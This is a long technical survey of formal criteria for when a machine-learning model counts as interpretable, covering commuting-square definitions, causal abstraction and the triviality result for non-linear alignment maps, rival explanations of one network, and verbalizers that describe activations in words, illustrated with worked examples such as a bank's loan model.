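| Picture | (X₁, X₂) | Y | Translated input | User's conclusion | Translated output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red zero | (0, 1) | 1 | not one, red | even | even |
| Zero, not red | (0, 0) | 1 | not one, not red | even | even |
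| One, not red | (1, 0) | 0 | one, not red | not even | not even |

For the red zero, the model outputs 1, which translates as "even". If the input is translated first, it becomes "not one, red". The user ignores the colour, reasons that a digit other than one must be a zero, and also concludes "even". The second row works the same way without the red. In the third row, the model outputs 0, which translates as "not even", and the user concludes the same because one is odd.

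The guess therefore holds for all three pictures, but the table has no picture of a red one. The definition covers every possible input, so someone still has to run the model on (1, 1). If the output were 1, the square would fail for that input. The user must also know that the pictures show only zeros and ones, because "not one" would not imply "even" if some showed a three.

Suppose instead that someone translates both X₁ = 0 and X₁ = 1 as "one". The user now receives the description "one, not red" for both the zero and the one that are not red. The user calls both odd, which is wrong for the zero. No other way of reasoning would help, because h would have to give two different answers for the same description. In general, some h makes the square commute only if any two inputs with the same translation also have outputs with the same translation. Renaming does no harm, so the Latin *unum*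 would work as well as "one".

### What the definition lets through

Barbiero and colleagues concede that, in principle, every function is interpretable. If τ leaves everything unchanged and h is a copy of m, such as a lookup table with one row for every input, the square commutes automatically. They find this encouraging because it lets scientists study any unknown function by proposing and testing translations and hypotheses. But it also means that calling a model interpretable doesn't distinguish it from any other until someone specifies the user.

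A careless translation can make the definition just as empty. If τ turns both "approve" and "refuse" into "decided", a user who always answers "decided" will never be wrong.

The definition also allows for degrees of interpretability. For example, Donald may understand positions 4 and 6 of the wheel but not position 8. Checking every input is feasible only for the smallest models.

An explanation that uses a simpler model requires two matches. If the bank explains its neural network with a rule list, the list has to match the network, and the officer's reasoning has to match the list. If each pair agrees on 95% of applications, the officer and the network may agree on only 90%.

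More seriously, the definition depends only on inputs and outputs. Any τ and h that work for the short rule in Dziugaite and colleagues' example also work for the long chain of conditions that computes the same function, so under the definition, the two are equally interpretable. In an appendix, Barbiero and colleagues also ask that users be able to foresee the effect of changing the model's parameters. That would help to distinguish the rule from the chain, but it effectively makes every parameter another input, so a model with a billion parameters would be even harder to check.

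### Fewer variables and matched concepts

The first repair is to compress the input. Suppose that K variables, together called C, preserve everything in the D original inputs X that bears on the output Y. Barbiero and colleagues express this with *mutual information*, written I(Y; C), which measures how much knowing C reduces one's uncertainty about Y. They require that

I(Y; C) ≈ I(Y; X), and I(Y; Xⱼ | C) = 0 for every input Xⱼ outside C.

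The second condition means that once C is known, no other input adds information. The user and the model then need to be compared only on the possible settings of C. If ten yes-or-no variables could summarize a 100-pixel picture in this way, the comparison would need only 1,024 rows, each covering every picture with the same summary.

The second repair concerns the translation. Take a collection of objects and a list of sentences that may be true of them. For a set of sentences T, let β(T) be all the objects of which every sentence in T is true. For a set of objects M, let γ(M) be all the sentences that are true of every object in M. A *concept* is a pair (T, M) that matches in both directions:

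T = γ(M) and M = β(T).

Suppose the collection contains a red one, a red zero, a one and a zero in other colours, and a red apple, and the sentences are "red", "one and not a fruit", "zero" and "even". "Red" is true of three objects, and no other sentence is true of all three, so "red" and those objects form a concept. The red zero is the only object for which "red" and "zero" are both true, but "even" is also true of it, so the matching set needs all three sentences.

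A translation is *sound* if each sentence is true of the same objects as its translation. Translating "red" as *rubrum* is sound, but translating it as *unum* is not, because some red objects are not ones. Translating "approve" as "decided" is also unsound, because the bank also decided about the applicants it refused.

Several sound translations may fit the same data. If every zero in the collection were red and nothing else were, a variable could be translated as either "red" or "zero", and the difference would appear only with a zero of another colour. Barbiero and colleagues discuss a case in which a model's variable labelled *unum* responds to zeros. Translating it as "zero" makes the square commute, but anyone who trusts the label will think it means "one". They conclude that choosing among sound translations takes extra information. For example, developers can fix the translation before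 training, or test the variables afterwards and relabel them.

With these repairs, Barbiero and colleagues prove that one can verify inference equivariance in fewer than exp(D) steps if and only if there is a summary C that loses no relevant information, has K < D variables, and comes with a sound translation for each variable and for the output. To show that these conditions are sufficient, they note that K yes-or-no variables have 2ᴷ settings, and 2ᴷ < exp(K) < exp(D). To show that the conditions are necessary, they argue that without them the table would be no smaller, or nobody could interpret the variables one by one.

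The theorem is weaker than it seems, because a summary with 99 variables instead of 100 satisfies it but still needs a table with about 6 × 10²⁹ rows. The second half of the proof also assumes that people can check a model only by filling in a table. But if the model and the user both add up points, people can compare the points instead.

The larger difficulty is that the theorem assumes soundness, and establishing soundness takes most of the work. Before the officer can rely on the model's variable "missed a payment", somebody has to check that it is true of the same applicants as the officer's phrase. If the model computes that variable from thousands of raw inputs, this means comparing the two on every possible application. There are as many of those as before, so the theorem only moves the exponential part of the check from the square to the translation.

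There may also be no suitable summary, meaning a small set of variables that the user has names for and can judge without the model's help. Barbiero and colleagues rely on the *manifold hypothesis*, the common assumption that real data such as photographs occupy only a small, low-dimensional part of the space of possible inputs, but they acknowledge that a lossless summary can be hard to construct. In a strict sense one always exists, because the model's own output is a single variable that preserves everything relevant to the output. But an officer could find out whether "approved by the network" applies to someone only by running the network.

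### The four symmetries

*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, which first appeared in January 2026, concludes that a user's ability to predict a model's output is "essential (but not enough)". It proposes four conditions, called *symmetries* because each requires some structure to survive a transformation. A model is interpretable to a user if it satisfies all four:

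- *Inference equivariance*: the square commutes for some h among the user's "mental models", the functions with which this user can reason.
- *Information invariance*: a much smaller set of variables preserves all the information about the output.
- *Concept-closure invariance*: the translation is sound.
- *Structural invariance*: the function from concepts to output has the properties that the user's mental models have. If the user can reason only in linear terms, it must be linear.

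The new conditions are the restriction to mental models and the requirement about structure. In one example, the model's output is likely to be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Its score, before conversion into a probability, is

α(x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂) + β,

which equals α + β if exactly one input is 1, and β otherwise. A student can reason only with weighted sums, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. To get the first three cases right, the student needs b = β and w₁ = w₂ = α, but the sum for two 1s is then 2α + β instead of β. A researcher can also use the piece max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is zero unless both inputs are 1. Giving it the weight −2α corrects the last case. The model is therefore interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

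This answers the objection about lookup tables, provided that the user's mental models don't include arbitrarily long tables. But the paper assumes that the set of mental models is given. Nobody has a list of the functions a loan officer can reason with, and Dhurandhar's definition had the same problem with its class H. A broad list would make nearly every model interpretable, while a narrow one would exclude models that officers use without difficulty.

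The conditions exclude many models. Decision trees fail when their inputs are single pixels, because pixels are not concepts. Sparse autoencoders fail because nothing restricts how the output follows from their dictionary entries, and models that compute readable concepts and then pass them to an ordinary neural network fail for the same reason. The paper hypothesizes that the four symmetries are sufficient, and responds to the objection that they may be incomplete by noting that researchers can add or refine symmetries as they identify new properties. This makes the framework adaptable, but it also makes the hypothesis hard to refute.

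### The Standard Interpretable Model

The Standard Interpretable Model, which Barbiero and colleagues published in June 2026, is a procedure for deriving definitions. It starts with premises about a user, restates each as a symmetry, and turns each symmetry into a quantity that is zero when the symmetry holds. Developers can penalize a model during training for values above zero, which only encourages the symmetry on the training data. They can also design the model's architecture so that the value is always zero, which guarantees the symmetry for every input.

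This definition applies mainly to the bounded formal user described earlier. Such a user might judge an apple "round" to degree 0.9 and "small" to degree 0.3, and multiply the two to get 0.27 for "small and round". Because the user can do only limited computation, a rule with a thousand conditions is not interpretable, even if every condition is clear. The giant lookup table is not interpretable for the same reason.

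Three premises apply to this user. The first is *concept alignment*, which requires the model's score for a concept to move in the same direction as the user's. If enlarging an apple raises the user's score for "size", it must also raise the model's score, by any amount. The second is that the output may depend only on the concepts. If turning an apple upside down changes none of the concepts, it must not change the prediction.

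The third premise, *hypothesis space alignment*, is that the function from concepts to output must be of a kind the user can handle. Barbiero and colleagues define each kind by the operations that leave its members unchanged. For example, a continuous function f is linear if f(c) equals the average of f(c + δ) and f(c − δ) for every c and δ. The function f(c) = c² is not linear, because the average is c² + δ², which differs from f(c) by δ².

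The commuting square does not strictly follow from these premises. An officer may rank applicants by "debt burden" in the same order as the model but give them different scores. Even if both then apply the same formula, they can reach different decisions.

Researchers can measure existing models against the constraints. To test concept alignment, Barbiero and colleagues made copies of a handwritten digit in increasingly strong red and asked three models that process both images and text which copies were redder. All three made many mistakes, and two sometimes changed their answer when the images swapped places. One of these, Moondream2, still had the necessary information in its internal representation. When the researchers used that representation to match each image to the nearest of a series of reference images sorted by redness, the resulting order was perfect. So a developer cannot assume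 that a variable with the right name has the right meaning, yet the theorem about checking depends on that assumption.

The second premise failed when Barbiero and colleagues tested the reasoning that a language model, Qwen2.5, writes out alongside its answers. The violation was above 0.8 on a scale where 0 means that the answer depends only on the written reasoning and 1 is the worst possible violation. For Steerling-8B, a language model built around roughly 33,000 labelled concepts, the violation fell below 0.1 once they counted the 500 most active concepts. But 500 is far too many for a person, who by the limit they cited can handle only about seven variables at a time. Leaving only 16 concepts active made the predictions worse.

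In their most important experiment, Barbiero and colleagues tested whether named concepts can carry all the information a language model needs. They trained small language models on simple stories, using 623 concepts. A model that predicted the next word from the concepts alone had a *perplexity* (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) more than ten times that of an ordinary model. The concepts had lost a lot of relevant information, so this vocabulary did not provide the compression that the theorem assumes.

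Their remedy is to add a *residual*, a second component that can use information outside the concepts:

f(z) = F(c(z)) + r(z),

where z is the model's internal representation of the text, c(z) are the concept scores, F is the interpretable part and r the residual. They train F on its own, so that r cannot influence what it learns, and anyone can later switch r off. They also train r so that changing a concept has the same effect on the full model as on F. The residual closed most of the gap in perplexity, and changing a concept still had about twice as much effect as in a model with an unrestricted residual.

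Barbiero and colleagues conclude from this that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". The results do not support such a strong conclusion. With the residual on, the output depends on things outside the concepts, which the second premise forbids, and with it off, the model predicts about as badly as the one that used only concepts. So the full model is accurate, but only one part of it is interpretable. If a bank used such a model, a regulator would have to ask about the full model, because that is what decides on the loans.

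The third premise is also lenient in practice. The models count as satisfying it because the step from concepts to words is linear, yet each word's score can be a weighted sum of 623 concepts. A user who cannot process a rule with a thousand conditions would do little better with such a sum.

### Which condition answers which objection

| Objection | Condition that addresses it | What remains open |
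|---|---|---|
| The user could be a lookup table | Structural invariance; the bounded user's limit on computation | Someone has to specify what the user can reason about |
| There are too many inputs to check | Information invariance | Checking that each concept applies to the right inputs |
| The translation may be wrong or empty | Concept-closure invariance; concept alignment | Several translations may fit the same data |
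| Matching outputs does not reveal the inner steps | Structural invariance, for the step from concepts to output | How the model computes the concepts |
| Named concepts may lose information | None; a residual restores accuracy | What the residual does |

Published criticism of the square itself is hard to find. The closest is *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026), which cites the August 2025 paper in support of a measurable definition and does not argue against it directly. It objects to any interpretation based on behaviour alone, because that describes what a model does but not how, so two components that work differently could receive the same explanation.

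Gauderis and colleagues also use a commuting diagram, but they apply it to the parts of the model. One map assigns an explanation to each part according to its place in the structure, another assigns one according to what the part computes, and the two must agree. They point out that this condition can also be met trivially, by describing a part as "a mathematical function", so they require that one can reconstruct what each part computes from its explanation, to within a chosen error ε. Barbiero and colleagues don't require this reconstruction, because their translation only has to work from the model to the user.

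A lookup table would pass the reconstruction test, because it records exactly what a part of the model does. Gauderis and colleagues deal with this by preferring the shortest explanation that is accurate enough, which penalizes long tables without requiring a list of the user's mental models. But they acknowledge that an explanation's complexity depends on the interpreter's goals, knowledge and computing ability, so they replace this measure with a bound that a computer can calculate from the model. Experiments of the kind Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed could test whether people find the explanations with the lowest bound easier to understand.

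## When does a successful translation show nothing about the model?

Inference equivariance does not rule out an explanation that predicts every output but describes steps the model never takes. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks use a stricter test, in which they change an intermediate step of the computation and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. A 2025 theorem showed that, if the translation may be arbitrarily complicated, nearly every network passes this test for every algorithm that solves its task. This undermines the inference, which many researchers had made, that a network that passes the test works as described.

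### Causal abstraction

Suppose a researcher thinks that a network carries out a certain algorithm. The algorithm has intermediate variables, each computed from earlier ones. An *intervention* sets one of them to a chosen value, whatever the input would have made it, and then runs the remaining steps. One can do the same to a network by overwriting some of its activations. The algorithm A is a *causal abstraction* of the network N if there are translations τ, for states, and ω, for interventions, such that

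τ(state of N after intervention i) = state of A after intervention ω(i)

for every intervention i that ω covers. This is another commuting square, but it has to commute when someone tampers with the computation as well as when it runs normally. In the stricter *constructive* form, each variable of the algorithm has its own separate group of units in the network. Without this requirement, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, the two can agree under every intervention and still leave it open where in the network each variable is.

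*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives the example of a circuit with four inputs, each 0 or 1. Its variable B₁ is 1 if the first two inputs are equal, B₂ is 1 if the last two are equal, and the output C is 1, or "true", if B₁ and B₂ are equal. Psychologists give children and chimpanzees puzzles of this form, in which the answer is yes if two shapes match and two faces match, or if neither pair matches.

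The network has two hidden layers of four units. Each unit adds up weighted values and replaces a negative result with zero. The first layer computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃).

Let a = h₁ + h₂ and b = h₃ + h₄, so that a is 0 if the first pair is equal and 1 if it is not, and b does the same for the second pair. The second layer computes max(0, a − b), max(0, b − a), a and b. The output unit gives these the weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, so the output is

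y = max(0, |a − b| − 0.99(a + b)).

The translation sets B₁ to 1 when h₁ = h₂, sets B₂ to 1 when h₃ = h₄, and maps the output to "true" when y is 0 or less.

For the input (1, 0, 1, 0), neither pair is equal, so a = b = 1. The network outputs max(0, −1.98) = 0, which translates as "true". The circuit also outputs "true", because B₁ and B₂ are both 0. Setting h₁ and h₂ to 0, the values they would have if the first two inputs were equal, gives a = 0 and b = 1. The output is then 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which translates as "false". The corresponding intervention on the circuit sets B₁ to 1 and leaves B₂ at 0, so C also becomes "false". With inputs of 0 and 1, the network matches the circuit on all four possible combinations of a and b.

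Nobody can try every case in a large network, so researchers sample. They run the network on one input, x, but replace the part that supposedly holds a variable with the value that part has on another input, x′. They make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the outputs. The *interchange-intervention accuracy*, or IIA, is the share of K such trials in which the outputs agree:

IIA = (1/K) Σ 1[ŷₖ = yₖ],

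where ŷₖ is the network's output after the k-th swap and yₖ is the algorithm's.

### Recoding the activations

Trained networks seldom store each variable in its own units. In an earlier study, Geiger and other colleagues could not match the equality circuit to groups of units in a trained network, but they could after rotating the activations. The usual method therefore starts with an *alignment map* φ, a reversible recoding of a layer's activations into the same number of new coordinates. The researcher assigns some coordinates to each variable and trains φ to make the IIA as high as possible. To intervene, the researcher recodes the activations, swaps a variable's coordinates, reverses the recoding and runs the rest of the network.

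The definition of causal abstraction doesn't say how complicated φ may be. Geiger and colleagues use a second circuit for the same puzzle to show how much freedom this leaves in choosing a recoding. This circuit computes D₁, which is 1 if the first pair is equal, and D₂, the final answer, worked out in one step from all four inputs. The output copies D₂, so D₁ has no effect on anything. But if we define B₁ as D₁, and B₂ as 1 when D₁ = D₂, we recover both variables of the first circuit, with the right values for every input.

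Setting B₁ to 0 in the second circuit then means setting D₁ to 0 and giving D₂ a new rule, which makes it 1 when the last two inputs differ. With such compound interventions, the second circuit matches the first perfectly. A sceptic would reply that whoever made these changes built the first circuit into the second.

### The theorem

In the general case the sceptic has a strong argument. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, considered any network and any algorithm for the same task. They proved that some alignment map gives a perfect match under every interchange intervention, provided that five assumptions hold:

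- One could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the networks behind most language models, have this property with probability 1 before training, if one ignores the rounding of numbers in a computer.
- At every layer, and for every possible answer, there are some activations that lead the remaining layers to give that answer.
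- The network is large enough to assign each variable of the algorithm a coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task on every input.

None of these is demanding for a large network, except perhaps the last.

The proof constructs φ layer by layer. If the inputs can be numbered, so can the activations they produce. The possible activations form a continuum, so almost all of them never occur. The proof first recodes the activations that do occur so that each coordinate has a different value for each activation. Any one coordinate then identifies the input, which is enough to look up the value of any variable in any algorithm.

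An intervention combines a coordinate from one input with coordinates from another. Such a mixture never arises when the network runs normally, so the proof can match it to any unused activations. It uses activations from which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm would after the intervention. In the equality task, for example, an intervention might replace the coordinate for B₁ on the input (1, 0, 1, 0) with its value on (1, 1, 0, 0). The circuit would then answer "false", so φ assigns the mixture to activations that make the later layers output "false".

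The map therefore contains the algorithm, whatever the network does. This is the lookup table from the previous section, moved from the user's reasoning into the translation. Two of the safeguards that Barbiero and colleagues added do not exclude it. One limits how much the user can compute, but here the computation happens in the translation. The other requires a sound translation, and this one is sound because it gives every variable the right value on every input.

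### Experiments with trained maps

Sutter and colleagues tried to find such a map, because a proof that one exists doesn't mean that anyone can find it. They compared direct assignment to units, linear maps (essentially rotations), and non-linear maps made from reversible neural networks of adjustable size.

The first experiment used a small network trained on the equality puzzle, with lists of four numbers in place of single digits. With linear maps, the IIA for the two-comparison algorithm was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones. From this alone, a researcher might have concluded that the network makes the comparisons early and then discards them. With non-linear maps, the IIA was close to perfect in all three layers, and it was above 80% even in a network with random weights.

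The next experiment used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences about two people. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the next word should be "Juana". The candidate algorithm picks the recipient using one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With non-linear maps, the IIA was 100% for randomly initialised models of every size. These models were untrained, so they could not do the task and had no algorithm for it. The theorem doesn't cover them, since it assumes a network that gets the answers right.

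The largest model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before the first step. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later, and the linear map came close only in the fully trained model, roughly following the model's own accuracy. So after training, a simpler map is enough, but the eight-layer score alone doesn't show this change.

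The most telling experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. The task was to decide whether a middle pair of items is equal and at least one of two outer pairs is equal too. Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to check the middle pair together with each outer pair, and then determine whether either check succeeded. They trained others to check first whether either outer pair is equal, and then check the middle pair. At the layer where they had built the algorithm in, linear maps gave a nearly perfect IIA for the right algorithm and only about 75% or 65% for the wrong one. Non-linear maps gave a nearly perfect IIA for both, so their scores did not show which algorithm the network used.

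Trained maps have limits. For the equality puzzle, Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that copies the first list of numbers and makes every comparison at the end. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map, although by the theorem a perfect map should exist. The non-linear map could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly, but with 1.28 million it never got above 55%, probably because it was too small to memorise so many. Geiger and colleagues infer from these experiments that the maps are strikingly hard to learn, but this is true only of the copying algorithm.

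### Putnam, Searle and the rock

The philosophers Hilary Putnam, in 1988, and John Searle, in 1992, raised a version of this problem. They argued that, on a simple view of what it means to run a program, almost anything runs almost any program. A program passes through a series of states, and so does a rock warming in the sun. If we label the rock's first state with the program's first state, and so on for the rest, then on this view the rock runs the program, and saying that a brain runs one would explain nothing.

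David Chalmers replied that the object must divide into parts that correspond to the parts of the program, and that these parts must affect one another as the program requires, even in situations that never arise. A rock does not meet this causal condition. Causal abstraction is a mathematical version of the same idea. Geiger and colleagues point out that the theorem of Sutter and colleagues is a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's or Searle's because it holds even when the causal condition is met. The theorem still doesn't apply to the rock, because the rock solves no task.

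Geiger and colleagues accept the conclusion. They keep a permissive definition, by which a network implements every algorithm that some translation can match to it, but deny that every such match is a good explanation. Their reason is that a perfect match gives perfect control, because anyone who has the translation can produce whatever effect the algorithm predicts. If the aim is to explain one fixed set of inputs and outputs, they find it hard to see what more one could ask for.

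A stricter definition could require that control over the output come from the network. To build the map in the proof, a person must already know the algorithm's answer in every case and choose activations that produce it. Overwriting the output would control it just as well. The permissive definition is consistent, but a regulator who learned that the bank's network "implements" a fair lending rule in this sense would have learned only that the network makes the same decisions as the rule.

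### Linear maps and the cost of complexity

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps. In the networks with known algorithms, linear maps identified the right algorithm and non-linear maps did not. One reason to expect this is that each layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums, so it can easily use information that a weighted sum can extract.

But some networks store information non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that record a symbol's identity by the direction of an activation and the symbol's position in the sequence by the activation's size. They knew of no demonstration that a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly. Even if none does, the restriction to linear maps depends on the assumption that networks store information linearly, and a test that relies on this assumption can't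 confirm it.

Linear maps can also find variables that are not there. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that they may link causally unrelated features so that they imitate the variable the researcher was looking for. In one test, a kind of linear map more flexible than a pure rotation let the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations are less prone to this, but they failed to recover meaningful variables in tasks that needed more flexibility. Linear maps too therefore involve a trade-off between missing real variables and finding false ones.

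One could penalise complicated maps instead of banning them. Researchers had already tried this with *probes*, small models trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn to work out the property itself and so reveal little about the network. Researchers have therefore proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, or counting the bits needed to describe it. According to Sutter and colleagues, the debate was never settled, and they see no principled way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy. Without one, we can't tell whether an eight-layer map with an IIA of 100% is better evidence than a linear map with 90%.

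Researchers may not need to decide how many points of IIA a layer is worth, however. They can report the IIA for maps of every size, and do the same for an untrained copy of the network. In the Pythia experiment, the eight-layer map scored about the same before and after training, so its score is no evidence about what the model learned. The linear map's score rose after training, so it is some evidence.

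### New inputs and better predictions

A map that has memorised its training examples should fail on new ones. Sutter and colleagues first tested their maps on new sentences that could contain familiar names. When they repeated the experiment with names the map had never encountered, it no longer worked on the randomly initialised model. On the trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear map did fairly well. This change removed the paper's most troubling result, the map's success on an untrained model, at least for the model they tried.

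In the experiment with known algorithms, the non-linear maps matched both algorithms even on new test inputs. Testing on new inputs can expose a map that has memorised names, but may not expose one that has learned the wrong algorithm.

A translation can also fail on new inputs. The hand-built equality network matches its circuit on inputs of 0 and 1. For the input (1, 0, 0.001, 0), neither pair is equal, so the answer should be "true". But with a = 1 and b = 0.001, the network outputs about 0.008, which translates as "false". Whether the network "compares two pairs" therefore depends on which numbers it will receive.

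Geiger and colleagues would judge a translation by whether it helps people predict what the system will do. People usually observe a small sample of behaviours and want to predict the rest, or what the same model will do after further training, rather than explain a fixed list. If a child solves the puzzle with shapes and faces because she compares two comparisons, she should also solve it with shapes and arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. Geiger and colleagues cite a similar result for language models. Huang and colleagues used linear maps to locate causal variables, which helped predict how models would behave on altered tasks, such as judging whether a price lies between two numbers when the price is in Turkish lira.

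This is the best reply because it rules out the map in the proof. Whoever builds that map must already know all the answers, so they cannot learn any from it. But prediction is as demanding a standard here as when researchers score explanations by simulation. Predictive success also comes in degrees, so it gives no natural point at which a network begins to count as running an algorithm.

### Several explanations of one network

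Even with simple translations, a network may have more than one perfect explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained small networks on logical functions and searched them exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first", then see whether either holds.

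Méloux and colleagues followed two common research strategies. They first began with candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could hold the algorithms' variables. They tried only two algorithms, and each matched the network with an IIA of 100% in several different places. They also began with parts of the network that compute XOR by themselves, then looked for a logical interpretation of the neurons. Many parts worked, and each had several consistent interpretations. In both strategies, they assigned variables directly to neurons, without elaborate recodings. XOR has only four possible inputs, which leaves few chances to rule out a rival explanation. Larger tasks offer more chances, but they also have more candidate algorithms and more places to put them.

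In statistics, a model is *identifiable* if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. Méloux and colleagues call explanations identifiable under a criterion if only one explanation can satisfy it. They do not insist that every criterion single out one explanation. Two explanations can both be right if they answer different questions or give different amounts of detail. But the rival explanations of the XOR network answer the same question at the same level of detail and name different mechanisms.

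Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to predict or control the outputs can use either one, because both passed the tests. It matters more to a regulator who asks whether the bank's network takes an applicant's district into account. If one perfect explanation has a variable for the district and another does not, the bank can report whichever it prefers. A criterion for this purpose would have to require reporting every explanation that passes, or at least searching for ones unfavorable to the bank.

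### Comparing models without interpreting them

If a network has many valid interpretations, checking whether two networks share an interpretation may be easier than stating what that interpretation is. Sun and Toneva (2026) propose such a test in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

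To apply the idea, they make variants of each network by altering parts that do not matter for the task, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. They then check whether a network's activations are more like those of its own variant or those of the other network, where "like" means that a linear map can turn one set into the other. If the two networks share an interpretation, the variant should be closer only about half the time. With p as the share of comparisons in which the variant is closer, the score is

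1 − |2p − 1|,

which is 1 when p is one half and 0 when the variant always wins.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks with known algorithms. They wrote six procedures, four that sort and two that count, for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same procedure scored high. Pairs with different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01, so the score also reflects how different two procedures are.

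They then compared Pythia models with OpenAI's older GPT-2 models on the task of naming a gift's recipient. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different mechanisms. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, although two Pythia models resembled a GPT-2 model more than expected. The largest Pythia model in the test, with 2.8 billion parameters, matched one with 160 million. A researcher could therefore study the small model and apply the findings to the large one, at least for this task.

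The method still requires a choice of which translations to allow. Sun and Toneva note, citing Sutter and colleagues, that if every alignment counts, any network can implement any interpretation, which makes all interpretations equivalent. Their theorems relate the difference between two interpretations to the difference between activations, but the guarantee weakens as the interpretations leave out more detail. The method also requires knowing which parts of a network don't matter, and for the language models this knowledge came from earlier work by people. Two networks can also share an interpretation that no human could follow. Once someone has found an interpretation of one model, the test is useful for extending it to another.

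### What a criterion must say about translations

A criterion that requires only some translation between the network and the user's terms is too weak, whether it compares outputs or internal states. It has to limit the translation as well as the user. Before anyone sees the score, it has to state which maps are allowed, which changes inside the network count as interventions, and which inputs the match must cover. It should also require running the same procedure on an untrained network and on rival algorithms, because those comparisons revealed that matches in the experiments of Sutter and colleagues showed nothing about the model.

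Suppose the bank says that its network has a variable for missed payments and uses it as a certain rule list does. To test this, the bank could fit a linear map to applicants from half its branches to locate the variable, then swap the variable's value between applicants from the other branches. With invented figures, the result might be that the decision changes as the rules predict in 95% of cases, compared with 60% for an untrained network and 70% for the best rival rule list. A claim of this form can turn out to be false, and another team can check it.

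The right class of maps depends partly on what the bank wants to show, so it can't be chosen on mathematical grounds alone. To show that the network uses missed payments, the bank should have to use a simple map, because a powerful one might succeed with any network. To show that the network does not use an applicant's district, the bank should also have to search with more powerful maps, because the network may store the district in a form that no linear map can find.

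## Do systems that put a model's activations into words meet a criterion?

A language model can serve as the translation map. This model, called a *verbalizer*, takes another model's activations as input and describes them in ordinary sentences, which are already in the user's terms. But a verbalizer is far more powerful than the eight-layer maps with which researchers found algorithms in untrained networks, so a fluent description is weak evidence by itself. How strong the evidence is depends on the test that the verbalizer had to pass in training. Some researchers have tested whether the verbalizer answers questions correctly, and others whether a second model can rebuild the activation from the description.

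### Training on known answers

In 2024 Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt built LatentQA, a set of questions about a model's activations, with answers they knew in advance. In one example, a user asks a chatbot to construct a logical paradox about quantum mechanics. The researchers record activations from the conversation and train a second model to answer questions about them, such as how the assistant engages the user. Because they know what the user requested, they know the right answer mentions paradoxes and quantum mechanics. In 2025 Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained verbalizers, which they call *activation oracles*, on about a million examples. These included questions like LatentQA's, yes-or-no classification, and predicting the words around a recorded activation.

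Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, explain how an activation gets into the oracle. They run the *subject model*, the one under study, on a prompt and record its activations h₁, …, h₁₀ at the last ten positions of one layer. The oracle's own prompt contains ten placeholders and a question. At an early layer, a program changes the oracle's activation rₖ at each placeholder to

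rₖ + s · ‖rₖ‖ · hₖ / ‖hₖ‖,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector and s is normally 1. The oracle thus receives the direction of hₖ, rescaled to a size it can handle, and then writes an answer as a chatbot would.

This design implies the criterion that a verbalizer is good if its answers are correct. Anyone with an answer key can score the answers, but the available keys mostly cover facts about the input or the instructions. Nobody has a key for what a model was planning, so a verbalizer that answers questions about plans has to generalize from other kinds of questions.

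### Training by rebuilding the activation

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do without an answer key. Their system, which Anthropic published in May 2026, has two parts, both of which start as copies of the subject model. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of one word of a fixed prompt and writes a text z of four or five short passages. The *reconstructor* keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads z, without seeing h or the original input, and outputs an estimate R(z) of the activation. Training minimizes the average squared distance between the two,

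L = E ‖h − R(z)‖²,

where E stands for the average over many activations and over the texts that the verbalizer writes for them. To make this number easier to interpret, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues convert it into the *fraction of variance explained*,

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing h̄ gives an error of 0.5 and the round trip through words gives 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than guessing the average scores 0.

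Training from plain copies was unstable. The verbalizer had never received an activation in place of a word, and it wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore gave both parts a *warm start*. They cut off snippets of text at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 which features a language model would be "thinking about" at the cut. Then they trained the verbalizer to produce Claude's summary from the activation at that point, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. Claude received only the text, so the summaries are guesses about the activation. After this stage, the FVE was usually 0.3 to 0.4.

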